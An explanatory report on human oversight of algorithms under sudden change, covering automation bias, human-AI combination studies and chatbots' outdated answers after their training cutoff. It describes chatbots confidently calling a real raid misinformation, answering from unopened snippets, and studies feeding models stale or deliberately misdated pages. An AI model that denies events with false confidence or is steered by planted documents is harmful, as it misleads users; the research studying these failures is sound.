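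These results are a poor guide to what experts would do in a crisis. The participants were not judges, and most finished in about ten minutes. In the crime tasks they had only the seven facts that the model had, and no extra information like the phone call an Allegheny worker hears. The experiment therefore tested whether people can weigh the same facts better than a model can when cases differ from its training data, not whether they can use information the model lacks.

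### Telling people which cases are unfamiliar

People may do better if the system flags cases that differ from its training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes experiments in which participants could adjust an AI's predictions. They should have made larger adjustments for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones, but their adjustments were too similar. Suppose a model's forecasts are correct for familiar products and 20 units too low for unfamiliar ones. Someone who adds 10 units to every forecast will always be off by 10, whereas adding 20 only to the forecasts for unfamiliar products would make every forecast correct.

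In the first experiment, participants who saw a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. A warning on unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, and an endorsement of familiar cases reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%.

This is a large effect for a simple message, but the message appears only when the inputs change. An airline could warn its staff about a booking made unusually close to departure. It would not warn them about an early booking from a customer who now fears a cancellation, because that booking looks the same as one from 2019. A warning system might even label the prediction as reliable, making people less likely to correct it after concept drift.

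*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports a related experiment with medical predictions from images, sound and motion data. Participants saw a score for how well each input matched the training data. They were more willing to make a medical decision based on a positive result when the score was high, and less willing when it was low, though this does not show that their decisions were correct. The effect was largest for images, perhaps because people could see for themselves what was unusual.

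Another approach is to tell people where a model tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave such descriptions to some of their 225 participants, who were detecting fake reviews or classifying satellite images or birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people recognize the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it did better. But this requires someone to know the model's weak points already, which may not be the case in the first weeks after an abrupt change.

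*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports that people who get no feedback on a model's accuracy judge it partly by how often it agrees with them. Agreement is a poor check after a sudden change. A planner and a model that both learned from last year's sales will agree about this year's, and the planner may take that agreement as evidence that the model works, even though both are wrong. Label delay makes this worse by postponing the feedback that would correct the planner.

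A chatbot's answer can contain other clues that it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Participants treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign that it was unreliable, and were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its sources contained helpful information. A risk score from 1 to 20 is a single number, so it contains neither contradictions nor sources.

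### Beating the person or beating both

Whether a model's help improves accuracy depends on whether the comparison is with the person alone or the model alone. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, a model 80%, and the person with the model's help 72%. The help raises the person's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the result is still 8 points below the model's accuracy on its own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a correction for small samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these figures correspond to a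 gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, collected 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone.

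AI agents did nearly all the searching for papers and extracting of numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models weaker than those available in late 2026. If models have improved faster than people have learned to work with them, the loss compared with AI alone may have grown.

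The averages in the 2024 analysis include cases with different results. Combining people and AI worked better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A sudden change that hurts the model's performance more than people's can therefore make a harmful combination useful, though this isn't guaranteed. In Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, people and the model were about equally accurate on unfamiliar cases, and combining them still produced no significant gain.

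Comparing a combination with the better of the two also assumes that someone knows which one is better, and an organization may not know this while conditions are changing. In this invented example, an organization spends half its time in each period:

| Accuracy | Ordinary period | After a sudden change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Person alone | 80% | 75% | 77.5% |
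| Person with model | 85% | 72% | 78.5% |

The combination does worse than the better of the two in each period but has the highest average, so an organization that could not tell when conditions had changed would do best to use it throughout. But if the sudden change lasted only a tenth of the time, the model alone would average 87% and the combination 83.7%. Human oversight would then be worth the loss in average performance only if failures were frequent or serious enough.

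The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. Deferral rules like those in content moderation are another way to divide it. The researchers caution that the finding is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

### A test for human expertise

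A person who is less accurate than a model may still know something useful that the model does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a way to test for this. They ask whether a person's judgment still predicts the outcome among cases that look identical to the model. If h is the person's judgment, x the model's inputs and y the outcome, a person who adds nothing satisfies

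P(y|x, h) = P(y|x).

In words, anyone who already has the inputs learns nothing more about the outcome from the person's judgment.

To illustrate the test, suppose a hospital finds 20 pairs of patients, each pair with identical recorded inputs. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient, and the hospital later learned which ones had needed treatment.

1. In 12 pairs, the doctor made the same decision about both patients, or both had the same outcome. Swapping the two decisions would not change the number of mistakes, so these pairs are uninformative.
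2. In the other 8 pairs, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of them needed treatment. The doctor admitted the right one in 7 of the 8.
3. A doctor with no extra information would be right in each of these pairs with a probability of one half. The chance of being right in at least 7 of 8 is (8 + 1)/2⁸ = 3.5%.

The hospital would have fairly good evidence that the doctor knew something that was not in the inputs. Alur and colleagues do the same calculation by computer. They swap the decisions within each pair at random, count the mistakes, repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones. They settle ties at random, which would lower the figure in this example to about 2%. When few cases are identical, they pair the most similar ones, which makes the test less exact.

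They applied the test to 3,617 emergency room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often judge how dangerous such bleeding is with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it, and 55% of their decisions were right. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with almost no increase in missed serious cases.

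Nevertheless, the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This may be because doctors can ask patients whether they take blood thinners, which worsen bleeding and are not part of the score.

Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, so the test is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it doesn't measure how often that information would improve a decision. Passing the test also doesn't mean that doctors should override the score freely. The hospital might do better to add blood thinners to the score's inputs, or to ask doctors only for facts the score omits.

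The result also depends on which inputs the model is supposed to have. Among Allegheny families with the same displayed score, the call workers' choices seem to have reflected real differences in risk. But much of their advantage may have come from records that the tool should have read correctly. To find out whether the workers had information that a working model would lack, researchers would have to compare families with the same correct inputs.

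After a sudden change, testing people's judgment on old cases is not enough. Doctors who could recognize dangerous bleeding in 2018 did not necessarily have useful information about COVID-19 in March 2020 that an algorithm lacked. A new test can't be done until the outcomes of new cases are known.

The method also works poorly when a decision changes the outcome. If a doctor admits a patient and treatment prevents a crisis, the admission can look like a mistake. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose advice is meant to change how students do. The adapted test checks whether advisers' actions predict students' later results in ways that administrative data cannot explain. Passing is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers used private information to choose whom to help.

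### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also stay aware of the danger of automation bias. This duty was originally due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

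Green had already objected to such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which people do badly. He also argued that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

The experiments give the first argument considerable support. Participants repeated a model's mistakes, and a more detailed explanation did not help them stop. These results give no reason to think that telling people about automation bias is enough to prevent it.

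The best evidence that people can notice wrong predictions comes from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers' freedom to contradict the tool limited the harm from its wrong scores, and they warn against full automation. The experiments with warnings also suggest that people's ability to oversee a model can improve. Warnings on unfamiliar cases and endorsements of familiar ones together roughly halved participants' distance from the best prediction.

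The two sides are partly answering different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether a county that uses a risk score is safer if people can overrule it, and in Allegheny it probably was. Green asks whether having those people there is a good reason to adopt the score. An agency could accept both arguments by letting staff overrule the score without counting them as a safeguard until it had measured how many errors they catch.

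An agency could not ethically give workers false scores in open cases, but it could test them on closed cases whose outcomes it already knows. Suppose it changes the scores in 50 of 200 closed cases, and workers reject 30 of the 50 false scores and 45 of the 150 correct ones. They have caught 60% of the errors but overruled 30% of the correct scores. Without the second figure, the agency might mistake a general distrust of the tool for an ability to recognize its mistakes.

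## Language models and events after their training data ends

An outdated answer from a chatbot can be as hard to recognize as a wrong risk score. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If a company later changes its chief executive, or a medical society withdraws a recommendation, the correct answer to the same question changes, which is a form of concept drift. What the model learned stays the same until its developers train it again. Most chatbots can search the web, which corrects most outdated answers, but a chatbot may fail to search, read too little of what it finds, or give the old answer even after finding the new one.

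### Where a model's knowledge ends

New models are already months out of date at release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with a stated cutoff of April 30. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7 with a stated cutoff in June. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

A model may also know little about the last months before its cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) uses the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source reaches, and found that it often differed greatly from the reported cutoff. One cause is that even a recent copy of the web contains many old pages. Another is that developers fail to remove all duplicates from the training text. If the text includes 200 pages that name a company's former chief executive and five that name the new one, the model may give the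 old name even though the change came before the cutoff.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested language models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The models had to answer without searching. The researchers then estimated the month in which each model's accuracy finished falling to a lower level.

| | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level |
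|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 seems to match its stated date, but its accuracy began to decline in October 2025, eight months earlier. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found a similar gradual decline when they tested older models on medical guidelines. They suggest that new guidelines appear in fewer texts than long-established ones.

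The two GPT models knew some facts from after their stated cutoffs, although the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain and could be as early as March. This may be because developers sometimes add newer text late in training. All these dates apply to financial facts, and a model's knowledge of medicine or law could end at a different time.

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMLagBench* that Grok 4, a 2025 model, gave a date a year earlier than the one its developer had stated.

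### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid, and CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes the results. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation.

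Both systems could search the web. Two days after the raid, CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days, so CJR attributes the first answer to a failure to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots use an automatic rule to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to spend less computing power on the answer. CJR's comparison relies on single answers, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, but it does show that the training cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

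The Indian news site Republic World published its own test on January 5 as *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026). Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT found news reports of it but presented them as speculative. When the reporter asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and added that Donald Trump was not the sitting president, although he had been in office for almost a year. ChatGPT had therefore found current reports for one question and relied on older training data for another in the same test.

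Journalists who already knew the answer caught these errors. Someone who had heard only a rumor would have received a confident denial. The companies have since released newer models, so the case doesn't show how often current chatbots make this mistake.

### Searching without reading

A rule for when to search has to identify questions whose answers may have changed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Kale in which four models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it. A question about a military raid clearly concerns recent news, but many other questions contain no sign that they depend on recent information. Pęzik and colleagues asked an older model, Llama 3.1, whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed help. The model answered from outdated American standards without mentioning that the European Union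 had made that level its limit in February 2024.

A model that does search may stop too soon. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

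This question came from a set of 225 facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search. With search, 93.5% of its answers were correct, excluding questions it declined to answer. But in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, Luna relied entirely on snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result.

The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations, whose underlying models anyone can download, identical search results. The table combines all seven.

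| | Opened no page | Opened a page but didn't cite it | Cited a page it had opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Answers contradicted by the cited page | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some of this difference may be due to the models themselves, because the weakest, qwen3-8b, was also the most likely to open no page. A second experiment gives better evidence that reading helps. When gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes, all 14 without opening a page. When the researchers put the page directly into the prompt, it accepted none. For qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 to 8 of 49, so reading the right page was not always enough.

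### When old and new facts conflict

A language model can contain both the old and the new version of a fact, as *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) points out. When a retrieved page supports the new version, the outcome depends on how strongly the model already favors the old one. A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose a model gives each possible answer a score,

score = support from training + effect of the retrieved page,

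and chooses the answer with the highest score. Training gives a footballer's old club a score of 6 and the new club a score of 1. The page adds 4 to the new club but takes only half a point from the old one. The old club wins by 5.5 to 5, even though the page changed both scores in the right direction.

Walters and colleagues found a pattern like this inside three open-weight models. They measured how strongly each model favored the two clubs at successive stages of its calculation. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club scored higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final stages. The page had raised the new club's score without lowering the old club's enough. However, the prompt also stated the old club as a fact, so the conflict was between two texts as well as between a text and the model's training.

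Retrieved text may itself be outdated, so telling a model always to follow it does not solve the problem. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or online platform rules had been reversed. They gave models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without documents. A Llama model then changed 30% of its answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, these figures rose to 66% and 75%.

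*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 questions about changing facts. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in 2026, from 48.6% to 70.1%. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, the most common reason was that other pages in the search results misled them even though they had found the right information. Many of the questions came from a set whose writers had revised each one until leading models failed, so ordinary questions should produce fewer errors.

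The researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026, with fixed sets of pages. In one version it answered directly, and in the other a model first checked each page and removed the unsuitable ones.

| Pages added to the correct ones | Answering directly | Removing unsuitable pages first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | not tested |
| Outdated pages | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 61.8% | 58.3% |
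| The same, plus false and misdated pages | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.7% | 43.1% |

Ordinary outdated pages lowered the accuracy of direct answers by only about 6 percentage points. Most of the loss in accuracy came from pages that the researchers had designed to deceive, by changing a name in a correct page or putting a new date on an old one. Judging the pages before answering helped greatly with these deceptive pages but made little difference with unaltered pages that were merely old.

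### Medical guidelines

In 2025, the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its American approval for urothelial cancer, which usually begins in the bladder. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to explain how a model with older knowledge could recommend a treatment that guidelines no longer support. The model might also cite evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline, which would make the mistake harder to detect.

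Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to medical recommendations and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with text from the updated guideline. The answers of the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of cases and were clinically correct in 91.6%, but included everything important about the change in only 77.9%. An answer might, for example, mention that a guideline now recommends a drug but leave out the restriction to patients under a certain age.

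About one answer in twelve from the best model was clinically wrong, even though it did not have to find the right document. GPT-5 graded the answers, so two clinicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The clinicians judged 52.0% of these complete, compared with 57.3% according to GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5's grades were slightly too high. The clinicians considered 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong.

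The researchers also told Qwen3-4B to give the new guideline priority over the old one. With this instruction, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that included every detail of the new advice hardly changed.

### Keeping the sources up to date

The people who maintain a document collection can prevent some of these errors in advance, for example by letting the model search only documents that experts keep current. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built for the guidelines of NICE, which issues official clinical guidance in the UK. In tests by Guan and colleagues, one set of medical search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to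 76.6%, which suggests that the choice of sources matters. In one failure, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other web pages, and the researchers attribute the error to conflict between the guideline and those pages. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may handle such conflicts better.

Dates and labels on documents also help. Ahmed and colleagues ranked recent documents higher, which reduced errors caused by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the gain depended on accurate dates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a program that removes superseded facts before they reach the language model. It also reports that the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems fell by up to 14 points when the researchers deleted labels such as "outdated" from an earlier test. They deleted the labels to make the test harder, but the result implies that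 it helps when a librarian marks an old guideline as superseded.

Models may rely too heavily on a page's date and web address. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and deceptive pages lowered it by 23.6 points. A wrong date in a hospital's document collection could therefore cause harm. The newest document is also not always the right one, since a new guideline for children doesn't replace an older one for adults.

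If the people who maintain a collection received an alert whenever a guideline changed, they would know which documents to replace. None of these studies tested such alerts. The experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closest, because it gave the models both the old and the new text. Even the best model made clinical errors, so a hospital that uses alerts would still need a clinician to approve the answers.

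That approval is also imperfect. The two clinicians in the study agreed on whether an answer was clinically correct in 86% of cases before they discussed their disagreements. They were also looking for the effects of a known change, whereas a busy doctor may not know that the guideline has changed. A doctor who learned the old recommendation may approve an outdated answer because it is familiar, even without automation bias. Approval is more likely to work if the doctor sees the current guideline next to the answer.

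### Comparison with a forecasting model

People can correct a language model much faster than a forecasting model. EDF's electricity model needed several days of lockdown data to adjust, but a language model can use a single sentence published that morning. Li and colleagues tested something similar with company earnings. When GPT-5.6 Sol recalled earnings per share from memory, it was right for 87% of results published before its knowledge began to fade and 31% of those published after it had faded. When the researchers supplied earlier financial reports and asked for a forecast, its errors were larger in the later period, but the increase was not significantly greater than an older comparison model's. The loss of remembered facts apparently did little harm when the model had the documents it needed.

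However, a forecasting model's mistakes are easier to detect than a chatbot's. EDF could compare each forecast with the next day's meter readings. A chatbot's answers go to many separate readers, and usually nobody records whether they were right. An outdated answer is also as fluent as a current one. In the PayPal example, the model gave a direct yes and a source.

Opening the cited source would often expose an outdated answer. When Walters and colleagues asked for answers with sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 for current ones. Opening the source would not have been enough to expose the PayPal error, because the cited article was itself out of date. A reader would also have needed to check the article's date.

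There is less evidence on whether users make such checks, because these studies tested models rather than users. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the content of ChatGPT's sources influenced participants, so at least some of them probably read those sources. But the study was about answering questions correctly, and people using a chatbot at home or at work may check less. CJR objects to leaving these checks to users at all, because users can't see how a chatbot decided whether to search. Chatbots could make checking easier by showing whether they searched and the date of each page they opened.
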